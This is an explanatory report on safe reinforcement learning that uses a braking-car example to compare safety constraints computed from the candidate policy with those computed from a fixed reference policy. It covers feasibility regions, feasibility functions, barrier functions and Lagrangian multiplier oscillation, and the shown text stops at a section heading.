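# Choosing the Reference Policy for Safety Constraints in Safe Reinforcement Learning

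## Safety constraints in reinforcement learning and the policies they refer to

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements that the agent must respect while it does so. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as maximising cumulative reward while satisfying safety constraints during both training and deployment. They name autonomous driving, healthcare and robotics among the fields that need it.

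Training usually proceeds in rounds. In each round, the algorithm replaces the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, with a better one and has to make sure the new policy is safe. An action that does no immediate harm can still make an accident unavoidable a few seconds later, so the algorithm has to judge safety over a long horizon, and the outcome then depends on the policy the agent follows. The algorithm can compute the safety constraint from the policy it is choosing in the current round, or from a policy that stays fixed during the round, most often the one the previous round produced.

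### Markov decision processes and policy iteration

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a braking car as a test case, which will serve as the example throughout. The car drives straight towards a stationary obstacle. Its state x is the pair (d, v), where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. Its action is an acceleration a between −10 and 0 m/s², so it can coast or brake, but cannot steer or speed up. Every tenth of a second, the distance falls by 0.1v and the speed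 changes by 0.1a. The reward is −a², so gentle braking incurs a small penalty and hard braking a large one.

A policy π assigns to every state an action, or a probability for each action. "Brake at 5 m/s² until the car stands still" is a policy. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ below 1, this sum stays finite even when the task never ends, as *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100 when γ is 0.99. The value function V^π(x) gives the expected return from state x when the agent follows π, and J(π) is its average over the states in which runs begin. With the same γ, for a car travelling at 10 m/s, full braking takes ten steps and has a value of about −956. Braking half as hard takes twenty steps and has a value of about −455. A car that never brakes hits the obstacle but has a value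 of 0, the highest possible, so an agent trained on reward alone will not learn to stop.

Policy iteration, the basic procedure for finding a good policy, alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation computes the current policy's value function. Policy improvement then changes the policy's action in each state where taking a different action first, and following the old policy afterwards, would have a higher value. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, each such change strictly improves the policy. The procedure must end because a problem with |S| states and |A| actions has at most |A| to the power |S| deterministic policies. Modern algorithms replace the exact calculations with neural networks and small steps, but many keep the alternation.

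Every round therefore involves two policies, even without safety constraints, because the improvement step evaluates new actions using the value function of an old policy. The candidate policy, π, is the one the algorithm is optimising in the present update, and the previous policy, π_k, is the one the last iteration produced. The common phrase "current policy" is best avoided because Yang and colleagues use it for π, whereas *CSPO* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation under cost limits, uses it for π_k.

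### Cost budgets and state-wise constraints

Most work on safe reinforcement learning extends the MDP to a constrained Markov decision process. Every step then carries a cost c as well as a reward, and the expected discounted sum of costs under a policy, J_c(π), must not exceed a cost budget d:

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. Energy is the cost, and the battery's charge is the budget, usually written *d*. The car may use more energy on one stretch of road if it uses less on another.

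This kind of budget limits the average cost, so a policy that has a cost of 0 on nine out of ten runs and 10 on the tenth meets a budget of 1. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the constraint does not guarantee a cost of at most d on every run, and that experimenters can only estimate the expected cost from a finite number of runs.

A state-wise constraint is stricter because safe behaviour at one moment cannot offset a violation at another. It requires h(x) ≤ 0 in every state the agent visits, where h is a function that the task supplies. For the braking car, h(x) = −d, which is at most zero as long as the car has not passed into the obstacle. Kushwaha and colleagues also list a drone's altitude corridor and a torque limit in a robot's joints, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware.

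The two kinds of constraint coincide when the budget is zero and the cost marks violations. Let c(x) be 1 if h(x) > 0 and 0 otherwise. The discounted cost of a run is c(x₀) + γc(x₁) + γ²c(x₂) + …. No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero, which means that h(x) ≤ 0 at every step. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2023) gives this argument for deterministic systems. In stochastic systems, an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. *FISAR* (2020) makes the same conversion for undiscounted tasks of finite length.

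The equivalence holds only when the budget is zero. With γ at 0.99, a single violation after 230 steps, which is 23 seconds in the car's time steps, adds less than 0.1 to the discounted cost, so a budget of 0.1 would permit it. A designer can still choose the costs so that a budget bounds the probability of an accident. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to an unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) to a safe one, over the T+1 steps of a run. Without discounting, these costs add up to the number of unsafe steps minus δ. Keeping the expected total at or below zero therefore keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ, and the probability of any unsafe step cannot exceed that expected number. However, a policy can satisfy the limit on probability and still exceed the budget, for example if it enters an unsafe state with probability δ and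 then remains unsafe for ten steps.

Researchers disagree about how large the budget should be. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a paper on hard constraints, argues for zero wherever a violation means a wrecked robot or a road accident. Its reasoning is that any positive budget introduces an arbitrary notion of acceptable risk and turns what should be part of the problem statement into a tuning parameter. The common practice is to set a positive budget for each task according to its difficulty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) instead used a budget of 20 for every task it took from Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks. Returns collapsed on two of them, with the four methods earning between 0.73 and 1.90 on Push and between −2.73 and 2.62 on Button. A budget of zero can only lower the best attainable return further. The experiment therefore explains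 why benchmark designers avoid a zero budget, but it does not show how much harm is tolerable outside a simulator.

A positive budget can also become a state-wise constraint, provided that it applies to every run and not just to the average. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe the conversion in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm tracks the unspent budget, which starts at d. After each step, it subtracts the cost and divides the remainder by γ to allow for discounting. The run stays within its budget if and only if the remainder never falls below zero. For the electric car, without discounting, the remainder is the charge left in the battery, and the state-wise constraint is that the battery must never be empty.

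### Whose behaviour the constraint should measure

Knowing h is not enough to tell whether a state is safe in the long run. Take the braking car at 12 metres from the obstacle and 10 m/s. If it brakes at a constant rate b, it comes to rest after v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, and so covers v²/(2b) metres. Full braking, with b at 10, gives the shortest stopping distance,

v²/20,

which is 5 metres here. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 10 metres, and the car stops with 2 metres to spare. Braking at 2 m/s² would take 25 metres, and the car crashes. The value of h at the outset is −12 in all three cases. Whether the car stays safe depends on the policy as much as on the state.

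These distances hold in continuous time. In the simulation, the car moves at its old speed for a tenth of a second before each change in speed takes effect, so full braking from 10 m/s takes 5.5 metres instead of 5. Yang and colleagues still use v²/20 in their formula for the car's safety, and the difference does not affect the comparisons that follow.

The feasible region of a policy is the set of states from which that policy never violates the state-wise constraint. For a car that always brakes at 2 m/s², it contains the states with d ≥ v²/4. The maximum feasible region is the set of states from which at least one policy never violates the constraint. For the car, it contains the states with d ≥ v²/20. A car 4 metres away at 10 m/s is outside this region, so no policy can prevent the crash.

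The designer of an algorithm that updates a policy must choose which policy's long-run behaviour the constraint measures. Suppose that the previous policy always brakes at 2 m/s² and that the car is again at 12 metres and 10 m/s. A constraint computed from the previous policy requires that this policy could stop the car in time from both its current state and its state after the next step. At 10 m/s the previous policy needs at least 25 metres to stop, so the constraint has no solution, even though a car that braked harder would be in no danger. A constraint computed from the candidate policy admits any candidate that stops in time, including the one that brakes at 5 m/s².

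The candidate's constraint is harder to work with because the candidate's long-run safety changes with every adjustment, and the algorithm has to estimate it for policies that have never driven the car. The previous policy's long-run safety is a fixed function of the state (a feasibility function, in the terms of the next section), so the algorithm can compute it once and look up the value at the next state.

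### Four uses of a second policy

In this report, a reference policy is one that stays fixed during an update and that the algorithm uses to build the safety constraint. The most common choice is the previous policy. The term can be confusing because algorithms use a second policy for at least four different purposes, and the name would suit any of them. Authors also use other names, such as prior, return, baseline or old policy.

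The second policy's long-run safety may define the constraint, as when the car must stay where the previous policy could still stop. In an early case, *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), the agent may explore only where it can expect to get back to safety. The algorithm first finds the best "return policy" and its value function, then optimises exploration under a constraint built from them. This constraint is stricter than the original safety requirement, which was too hard to compute, so the agent may miss some safe exploration. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the designer supplies a cautious "prior policy" in advance. The agent tracks its costs so far and a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would still incur, and hands control to the prior policy when necessary to stay within the budget. In both cases, a different second policy would change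 what the agent may do.

A second policy can also be no more than a source of data. Running every candidate in order to measure its cost would be slow and possibly dangerous, so algorithms estimate that cost from the runs of an older policy. *CSPO* starts from a known identity:

J_c(π) = J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ).

The cost advantage A_c(s, a) is the extra cost of taking action a in state s and then following π_k, compared with following π_k from the start. E averages over the states and actions that the candidate visits. The identity is exact, and its left side is the candidate's own cost regardless of which older policy is used on the right. The constraint therefore measures the safety of the candidate rather than that of the previous policy, and replacing π_k with another policy would change the error of the estimate but not which candidates meet the budget.

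Some algorithms limit the distance between the candidate policy and a second policy, a constraint called a trust region. They commonly measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) uses such a limit between successive policies to bound the new policy's expected failures in terms of the old policy's. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) calls the second policy the "reference policy", which in its case is the language model before fine-tuning. A limit on distance does not by itself make the candidate safe, since a policy close to a dangerous one may be just as dangerous.

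Finally, the performance of a second policy may set the threshold that the agent has to meet. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a known "baseline policy" is already in use, and the learning agent must at no time do significantly worse. The constraint applies to reward and is a floor instead of a ceiling. Most methods of this type apply the floor to accumulated reward, so the agent can follow the baseline early on and build up a surplus to offset losses from later exploration. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) applies the floor to each episode separately, so the agent can't carry a surplus over. *Conservative Exploration* also points out that returning to the baseline may not help, because exploration may have led the agent to a state that the baseline would never have reached and from which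 even the baseline performs badly.

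## How the constraint used in training determines where a policy stays safe

A state-wise constraint covers infinitely many future steps, which no algorithm can check individually. Designers therefore train with a substitute, usually a condition on the next few steps, which may or may not keep the agent safe forever. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang and colleagues' tutorial with the braking car example, explains when it does. They first published the tutorial in April 2024 as *The Feasibility of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* and revised it in January 2026. A constraint computed from the candidate policy and one computed from the previous policy are both such substitutes, so the theory gives a common basis for comparing them.

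### Real time and virtual time

Yang and colleagues distinguish the time in which a policy runs from the time in which an algorithm looks for one. In real time, the car drives and the task imposes h(x) ≤ 0 at every step without end. The designer cannot alter this real-time constraint. In virtual time, the algorithm predicts what would happen under a policy it is considering. Here the designer is free to choose a function g and a finite horizon n, and to require

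g(x₀) ≤ 0, g(x₁) ≤ 0, …, g(x_n) ≤ 0,

where x₀ is the present state and x₁ to x_n are the predicted ones. The virtual-time constraint has to meet only one condition: g(x₀) ≤ 0 must imply h(x₀) ≤ 0, so that it never accepts a state that is already unsafe.

Earlier theories of feasibility come from model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, takes the first action, then replans from the new state. Because it replans at each step, the path it follows can differ from the path it planned. In one run with a five-step horizon, where a car was braking for an obstacle, the car's path differed from the plans made at steps 2 and 3. The path and plans agreed from step 4 onwards, but only because the car was already braking as hard as it could and could no longer avoid the obstacle.

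A model predictive controller always acts on a solution to its planning problem, so control theorists could treat feasibility as a property of the problem. But a reinforcement learning policy may violate its training constraint for thousands of updates, so Yang and colleagues define feasibility separately for states and for policies.

### Initially and endlessly feasible

A state is initially feasible if at least one policy satisfies the virtual-time constraint from it. These states form the initially feasible region, X_init.

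The simplest virtual-time constraint keeps the function h and checks it over the next n steps. With n = 2, a car 4 metres from the obstacle at 10 m/s is in an initially feasible state, since it will be 3 metres away after one step and about 2 metres after two. It will still crash, because it is outside the maximum feasible region.

A state is endlessly feasible if the constraint can still be satisfied at every later step, whichever constraint-satisfying policy the agent applies at each step. These states form the endlessly feasible region, X_edls. The definition covers every such policy because the algorithm picks among them by reward and may pick a reckless one. For example, a car 12 metres from an obstacle and moving at 10 m/s has plenty of room to stop. But braking reduces the reward and coasting does not, so under the two-step check the car coasts for as long as coasting passes. Coasting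 still passes at 2 metres, because two more steps take the car exactly up to the obstacle. At 1 metre, no action passes. The state at 12 metres is therefore initially feasible but not endlessly feasible.

Similarly, a policy π is initially feasible in a state if it satisfies the constraint from that state, and endlessly feasible if it also does so from every later state it reaches. The corresponding regions are X_init(π) and X_edls(π). Both properties depend only on the path π takes, so constant full braking is endlessly feasible at 12 metres and 10 m/s even though the state itself is not.

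Most work on safe reinforcement learning defines feasibility in real time only. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), for example, distinguishes states that are currently safe from states in which a given policy remains safe. A real-time definition is enough to describe a finished policy, but training one also requires knowing whether the problem in each update has a solution, which depends on the virtual-time constraint.

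### How the regions contain one another

Some containments follow directly from the definitions. An endlessly feasible state is initially feasible, and an initially feasible state is safe at present:

X_edls ⊆ X_init ⊆ {x : h(x) ≤ 0}.

For any policy π, and with X* for the maximum feasible region,

X_edls(π) ⊆ X_init(π) ⊆ X_init and X_edls(π) ⊆ X*.

X_edls(π) is contained in X* because π satisfies the virtual-time constraint in every state it visits, and g(x₀) ≤ 0 implies h(x₀) ≤ 0 in each of them, so π is safe to run anywhere in X_edls(π). The converse can fail because a policy may violate a strict virtual-time constraint without ever having an accident. Yang and colleagues observed this in a second task, in which a unicycle steers around a circular obstacle. Some runs started in states that violated the virtual-time constraint but hit nothing.

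The optimal policy of the virtual-time problem, π*, satisfies the constraint wherever any policy can, so X_init(π*) equals X_init. From any state in X_edls, π* is one of the permitted policies and so keeps the constraint satisfiable for ever. Together these facts give

X_edls ⊆ X_edls(π*) ⊆ X_init.

The region in which the best trained policy can be trusted therefore lies between two regions that depend only on the constraint and the car's dynamics. If the constraint leaves a wide gap between them, the reward determines where in that gap the policy's region falls.

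### Constraints that are too weak

One constraint is weaker than another if every policy that satisfies the other from a given state also satisfies it. Checking two steps is weaker than checking ten, and checking ten is weaker than the full real-time constraint. For a constraint A that is weaker than B, where B is in turn weaker than the real-time constraint, Yang and colleagues prove that

X_edls^A ⊆ X_edls^B ⊆ X* ⊆ X_init^B ⊆ X_init^A.

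Weakening a constraint therefore enlarges the initially feasible region and shrinks the endlessly feasible region. A state is initially feasible if at least one permitted policy exists for it, and a weaker constraint permits more policies, so more states qualify. A state is endlessly feasible only if every permitted policy keeps the constraint satisfiable, so fewer states qualify when the constraint permits more policies.

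In their braking experiments, Yang and colleagues ran a model predictive controller with the n-step check at different horizons and started an episode from each state to see whether it ended in a crash. With short horizons such as n = 2, the initially feasible region extended well beyond the maximum feasible region, and some cars that started with enough room to stop still crashed. As n grew, the initially feasible region shrank and the optimal policy's endlessly feasible region expanded. At n = 10, both nearly matched the maximum feasible region.

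Ten steps were enough because the car takes ten steps to stop from 10 m/s under full braking, so a ten-step check covers the whole manoeuvre. At that speed, the two-step check has a solution at distances of 1.9 metres or more, while the ten-step check has one only at 5.5 metres or more, which is the true stopping distance in the simulation. A faster car, or one with weaker brakes, would need a longer horizon.

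A poorly trained policy can be unsafe even under a good constraint. Yang and colleagues trained a neural network under the ten-step check. After 10 iterations, its feasible regions were small and the faster cars crashed. After 10,000 iterations, the regions were close to those of the controller. The constraint was the same throughout, so the early crashes came from incomplete training.

### Constraints that are too strict

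A virtual-time constraint can also be stricter than the real-time one. Both of its regions then lie inside the maximum feasible region, and states in which the car could be safe are lost. Yang and colleagues show this with control barrier functions, a tool from control theory. A control barrier function B is positive wherever h is positive, and from every state some action must satisfy

B(x₁) − B(x₀) ≤ −α(B(x₀)),

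where α is a strictly increasing function with |α(z)| ≤ |z|. In the braking experiments α(z) is 0.1z, and the virtual-time constraint becomes

B(x₀) ≤ 0 and B(x₁) ≤ 0.9 B(x₀).

If B(x₀) ≤ 0, then B(x₁) ≤ 0. A policy that satisfies the constraint therefore keeps the state in the set where B ≤ 0, so the set is forward invariant under that policy. Since a suitable action exists in every state of the set, X_init and X_edls both equal this set.

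For the car, Yang and colleagues wrote the barrier by hand as

B(x) = −d + kv².

The condition B ≤ 0 means d ≥ kv², where kv² is the distance a car needs to stop when it brakes at 1/(2k) m/s². With k = 0.5, the barrier requires enough room to stop at a braking rate of 1 m/s², which is 50 metres at a speed of 10 m/s. With k = 0.05, the braking rate is the full 10 m/s², the required distance at the same speed falls to 5 metres, and the set is the same as the maximum feasible region.

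In the experiments with the controller, the initially feasible region and the optimal policy's endlessly feasible region were identical for every k, and they grew as k fell. From the same starting state inside the region, the car began to slow at once with k = 0.5 but held its speed for a while with k = 0.05. An overly strict constraint therefore reduces reward even in states inside the feasible region.

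Yang and colleagues chose the factor of 0.1 by trial and did not verify that a suitable action always exists. For k = 0.05, one does not always exist. If the simulated car brakes fully from 5 metres and 10 m/s, it reaches 4 metres and 9 m/s, and B rises from zero to 0.05. The error is too small to affect the comparison between the two values of k, but it shows that a plausible formula may not be a valid barrier.

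Tightening a constraint that is already stricter than the real-time one never enlarges the initially feasible region, but it can enlarge the endlessly feasible region. Suppose the car must never crash and must also be at least 1 metre from the obstacle at the present step. A car at 12 metres may then stop half a metre short of the obstacle, where the constraint has no solution, so the state at 12 metres is not endlessly feasible. If the designer also requires a distance of 1 metre at all future steps, the car has to stop earlier and the same state becomes endlessly feasible.

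### The design rule

These results lead to a rule for choosing the virtual-time constraint:

X_init = X_edls = X*.

Computing X_edls directly requires checking every permitted policy at every step. If the constraint guarantees that X_edls equals X_init, an algorithm only needs to find the states where the constraint currently has a solution. If this region is also the maximum feasible region, the optimal policy is endlessly feasible in every state where safety is possible. The region's size affects reward as well as safety, because an algorithm can find the best policy only if the region contains the paths that policy takes.

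Yang and colleagues give two constraints that satisfy the rule. The first is the real-time constraint itself, which has an infinite horizon. The second requires that the present state be safe and that the next state lie in X*. This one is far more practical because it extends only one step ahead, but the designer needs a way to tell whether a state belongs to X*.

### Three feasibility functions

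A feasibility function gives this information as a single number for each state. F^π(x) is at most zero exactly when policy π, starting from x, never violates the real-time constraint, so one inequality replaces infinitely many. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adopts feasibility functions for this reason. Yang and colleagues describe three of them. In each formula, x₀ = x, π generates the later states, x′ is the next state, and c(x) is 1 if x violates the constraint, as before.

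The cost value function is the discounted cost of a run, held to a budget of zero:

F^π(x) = c(x₀) + γc(x₁) + γ²c(x₂) + …

F^π(x) = c(x) + γF^π(x′).

The Hamilton–Jacobi reachability function, named after the equation that control theorists solve to obtain it in continuous time, is the worst value of h along the whole path:

F^π(x) = max over t of h(x_t)

F^π(x) = max{h(x), F^π(x′)}.

The constraint decay function depends on N(x), the number of steps before the first violation:

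F^π(x) = γ^N(x)

F^π(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x))γF^π(x′).

If no violation ever comes, N(x) is infinite and the function is zero.

The second line of each pair is a recursive equation, so an algorithm can compute the function without following the path to its end. For the cost value and constraint decay functions, each application of the equation shrinks the error of a guess to at most γ times its previous size. Yang and colleagues point out in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that repeated application therefore converges from any starting guess. The algorithm can do this using sampled transitions, without the equations of motion.

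The functions give different values for a slow car that is half a metre from the obstacle and moving at 2 m/s. Its policy is never to brake, and the run ends when it enters the obstacle. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Step | Distance (m) | h | c | Cost value | Reachability | Constraint decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.1 | 0.729 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
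| 2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The recursive equations fill in the table from the bottom row up. All three functions are positive at every step, including step 0, where h is well below zero. The reachability value stays at 0.1 metres, the depth of the violation, because the worst violation comes at the end of the run. The cost value and the constraint decay value rise as the crash approaches, and they are equal only because the run stops at the first violation. If the simulator let the car move for one more step, to −0.3 metres, the cost value at step 0 would rise to 0.729 + 0.656 = 1.385 and the reachability value to 0.3, while the constraint decay value would stay at 0.729.

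With full braking from the same start, the car passes 0.3 metres and stops at 0.2 metres. The cost value and constraint decay functions are then zero and the reachability function is −0.2, so only the reachability function measures the safety margin. Yang and colleagues consider it better suited to tasks in which h is a continuous quantity such as a distance, whereas the cost value function usually works with a signal that only marks violations.

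The reachability function has a drawback in computation. Its recursive equation contains no discount factor, so repeated application need not shrink the error. Algorithms commonly use a discounted version instead:

F^π(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{h(x), F^π(x′)}.

Its solution approaches the true function as γ approaches 1, but for smaller γ it can be wrong about safety. For the car that never brakes, γ = 0.9 gives 0.08 at step 2, 0.042 at step 1 and −0.012 at step 0. The negative value at step 0 would classify a car on course for a crash as safe. With γ = 0.99, the value at step 0 is 0.088, which has the correct sign.

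Each of the three recursive equations has an optimal version, which replaces F^π(x′) with the smallest F*(x′) that any action can reach. The undiscounted F* is at most zero exactly on the maximum feasible region. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses the reachability form to define what it calls the largest feasible set. Control theorists often reverse the sign. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a state is safe when the function is at least zero, but the region is the same.

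### How barrier functions differ

The zero level of a control barrier function also encloses a set of safe states, but the designer chooses the set directly instead of deriving it from a policy's behaviour. Yang and colleagues consider this approach best for systems with few dimensions and known dynamics, where invariance can be proved. The chosen set may be smaller than necessary, and the definition of a barrier function includes no method for enlarging it. A feasibility function derived from a policy can in theory recover the maximum feasible region in any system. In practice, a neural network has to approximate the function, and its errors may keep the computed region from being forward invariant.

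The two approaches can use the same function. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the optimal reachability function as a natural candidate for a barrier, because its boundary is that of the maximal safe set. In the braking task, the barrier with k = 0.05 is −d + v²/20, which is also Yang and colleagues' reachability function for a car that always brakes fully.

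The resulting constraints still differ. At 12 metres and 10 m/s the function equals −7, and one step of coasting raises it to −6. The reachability constraint requires only that the next value be at most zero, so the car may coast. The barrier constraint requires at most 0.9 × (−7) = −6.3, so the car has to brake at about 3 m/s² or more. At this speed the barrier constraint allows coasting only at 15 metres or more. Yang and colleagues likewise found the controller less conservative with the reachability constraint, although the feasible regions were identical. Braking early smooths the approach to the boundary, which Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert, in *Viscosity CBFs* (2025), count among the safety guarantees of barrier functions.

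### Two constraints from each function

A barrier function belongs to a set of states, whereas each of the three functions F^π belongs to a policy. Yang and colleagues observe that all three functions therefore yield two virtual-time constraints. One uses the candidate policy π and applies only to the present state:

F^π(x₀) ≤ 0.

The other uses a fixed policy, such as the previous policy π_k, and applies to the present state and the next:

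F^{π_k}(x₀) ≤ 0 and F^{π_k}(x₁) ≤ 0.

The candidate policy affects the second constraint only through x₁, the state its first action leads to. Both constraints make X_init equal to X_edls, but only the candidate's constraint guarantees that these two sets also equal X*.

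## Constraints computed from the policy being optimised

Under the constraint F^π(x₀) ≤ 0, an algorithm accepts a candidate policy if following it would stay safe for ever. The corresponding constraint for a cost budget, J_c(π) ≤ d, also uses the candidate's own long-run behaviour. Neither constraint excludes a policy that meets the task's safety requirement. The difficulty arises during training, because most algorithms enforce these constraints only gradually, by penalising cost.

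### Why the constraint excludes no safe policy

Under this constraint, a state is initially feasible if at least one policy starting from it stays safe forever. The maximum feasible region X* is defined the same way, so the initially feasible region X_init equals X*.

The endlessly feasible region is the same set. Suppose the agent starts in x₀ and applies any policy π₀ that satisfies the constraint. Since π₀ stays safe for ever, it is also safe from the next state, x₁, so the constraint has at least one solution there. The agent may switch to a different solution at x₁, and the same argument then applies at x₂. The constraint stays satisfiable whichever solutions the agent picks, and Yang and colleagues conclude that

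X_init = X_edls = X*.

When the braking car is 12 metres from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s, the constraint allows even a policy that coasts for six steps and then brakes fully. The car covers 6 metres while coasting and 5.5 metres while braking, so it stops half a metre short. The constraint excludes a policy that coasts for seven steps, because the car would crash.

The budget form also accepts every policy that meets the budget, but J_c(π) is an average over starting states. If the budget is zero and even a small share of runs begin outside X*, every policy has a positive expected cost and J_c(π) ≤ 0 has no solution, although the car could be safe from all the other starting states. A designer who imposes F^π(x₀) ≤ 0 separately for each starting state can leave out those outside X*.

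### A function that changes with every candidate

The reachability function F^π changes whenever the candidate policy does. If the car brakes at a constant rate b from 12 metres away at 10 m/s, then in continuous time F^π = −12 + 100/(2b). This equals −7 for b = 10, −2 for b = 5 and 0.5 for b = 4, where the positive value means a crash. A neural-network policy has no such formula, and changing its action in one state can change F^π in every earlier state that leads there.

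According to Yang and colleagues, algorithms usually approximate F^π by importance sampling, which reuses runs of another policy and gives more weight to actions that the candidate policy would choose more often than that policy. The approximation worsens as the candidate moves away from the policy that produced the runs, which is one reason for using trust regions.

### The Lagrangian method

Even with a good estimate, the algorithm still has to find the best policy among those that satisfy the constraint. The Lagrangian method replaces this constrained problem with a series of unconstrained ones. It subtracts a penalty from the return:

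L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

The multiplier λ is at least zero and acts as the price of one unit of cost, measured in reward. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the latest policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Update the critics, which are neural networks that estimate the policy's return and cost.
3. Hold λ fixed and change the policy so that L increases.
4. Update the multiplier: λ ← max{0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)}, where η is a small step size.

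The penalty weight rises while the policy exceeds the budget and falls while the policy stays below it, so the designer does not have to set the weight by hand. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that setting it by hand can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself.

Step 3 has no constraint, so it always has a solution, but the new policy may exceed the budget. The algorithm responds only afterwards, by raising the penalty.

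### What a zero duality gap guarantees

Let P* be the highest return of any policy within the budget, and let D(λ) be the maximum of L(π, λ) over all policies. D(λ) is never below P*, because a policy within the budget has J_c(π) − d ≤ 0, so the penalty term cannot reduce its return. The dual problem is to find the multiplier λ that minimises D(λ). If the minimum, D*, is greater than P*, the difference is called the duality gap, and no multiplier makes the penalised problem equivalent to the constrained one.

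The dual problem is convex and has only one variable per constraint. The original problem is not convex in the policy, so in general there could be a gap between their optimal values. Paternain and colleagues prove that this gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below the budget, J_c(π) < d (Slater's condition).

Their proof describes a policy by its occupation measure,

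ρ(x, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(x_t = x, a_t = a),

which is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state x taking action a. Return and cost are both linear in ρ, and the set of all occupation measures is convex. For any two policies, there is therefore a third whose return and cost both lie exactly halfway between theirs. It follows that the best attainable return is a concave function of the budget. Together with Slater's condition, this closes the gap.

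The result nearly carries over to sufficiently expressive neural networks. If a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total difference of ε in every state, its occupation measure differs from that policy's by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ is 0.99.

The theorem assumes a single, fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which a transition probability can lie anywhere in a range and the gap is positive. The gap is zero when the range shrinks to a point.

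Even with known dynamics, constrained learning may take more than ordinary learning plus what *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the "relatively simple task" of finding the multipliers. The theorem only equates two optimal values. Paternain and colleagues point out that it provides no procedure for reaching them, since computing D(λ) for a single λ already requires solving a full learning problem. The theorem also does not cover the policies produced during training. Even at the best multiplier, a policy that maximises L may exceed the budget.

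### Oscillation between a safe and a risky policy

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the agent has a safe policy with reward 1 and cost 0, and a risky policy with reward 2 and cost 50. The budget is 25. Then

L(safe, λ) = 1 + 25λ and L(risky, λ) = 2 − 25λ.

The risky policy is better when λ is below 0.02, and the safe policy is better when λ is above 0.02. At 0.02, both give 1.5, the smallest value of D(λ). An agent that tosses a fair coin before each run to choose between them also earns 1.5, at an expected cost of 25, so the duality gap is zero.

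If the algorithm finds the best policy for each multiplier, starting from λ = 0 with η = 0.00032, the multiplier changes by 0.008 in each round.

| Round | Multiplier | Best policy | Cost | Average cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Risky | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.008 | Risky | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.016 | Risky | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.024 | Safe | 0 | 37.5 |
| 5 | 0.016 | Risky | 50 | 40 |
| 6 | 0.024 | Safe | 0 | 33.3 |

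From round 3 onwards, the two policies alternate. The average cost falls to 25.5 after 100 rounds and approaches 25, but neither policy has a cost near the budget. A smaller step size brings the multiplier closer to 0.02 but still leaves both costs far from the budget. A guarantee for the average of all policies (average-iterate convergence) is therefore weaker than a guarantee for the last policy (last-iterate convergence), which is the one a designer would normally deploy.

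Practical algorithms take small steps instead of jumping to the best policy, but they can oscillate too. Let p be the probability of following the risky policy, so that

L = 1 + p − λ(50p − 25).

A gradient step of size α changes p by α(1 − 50λ), while the multiplier changes by η(50p − 25). Both changes are zero only at the solution, p = 0.5 and λ = 0.02. From a low starting price, p keeps rising until λ reaches 0.02, by which time p is too high. The multiplier then keeps rising until p has fallen back to 0.5, by which time λ is too high. If both updates use the values from the previous round, the quantity

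η(p − 0.5)² + α(λ − 0.02)²

grows by a factor of 1 + 2500αη in every round. The pair spirals outwards until p reaches 0 or 1 or the multiplier reaches zero.

### Damping the multiplier

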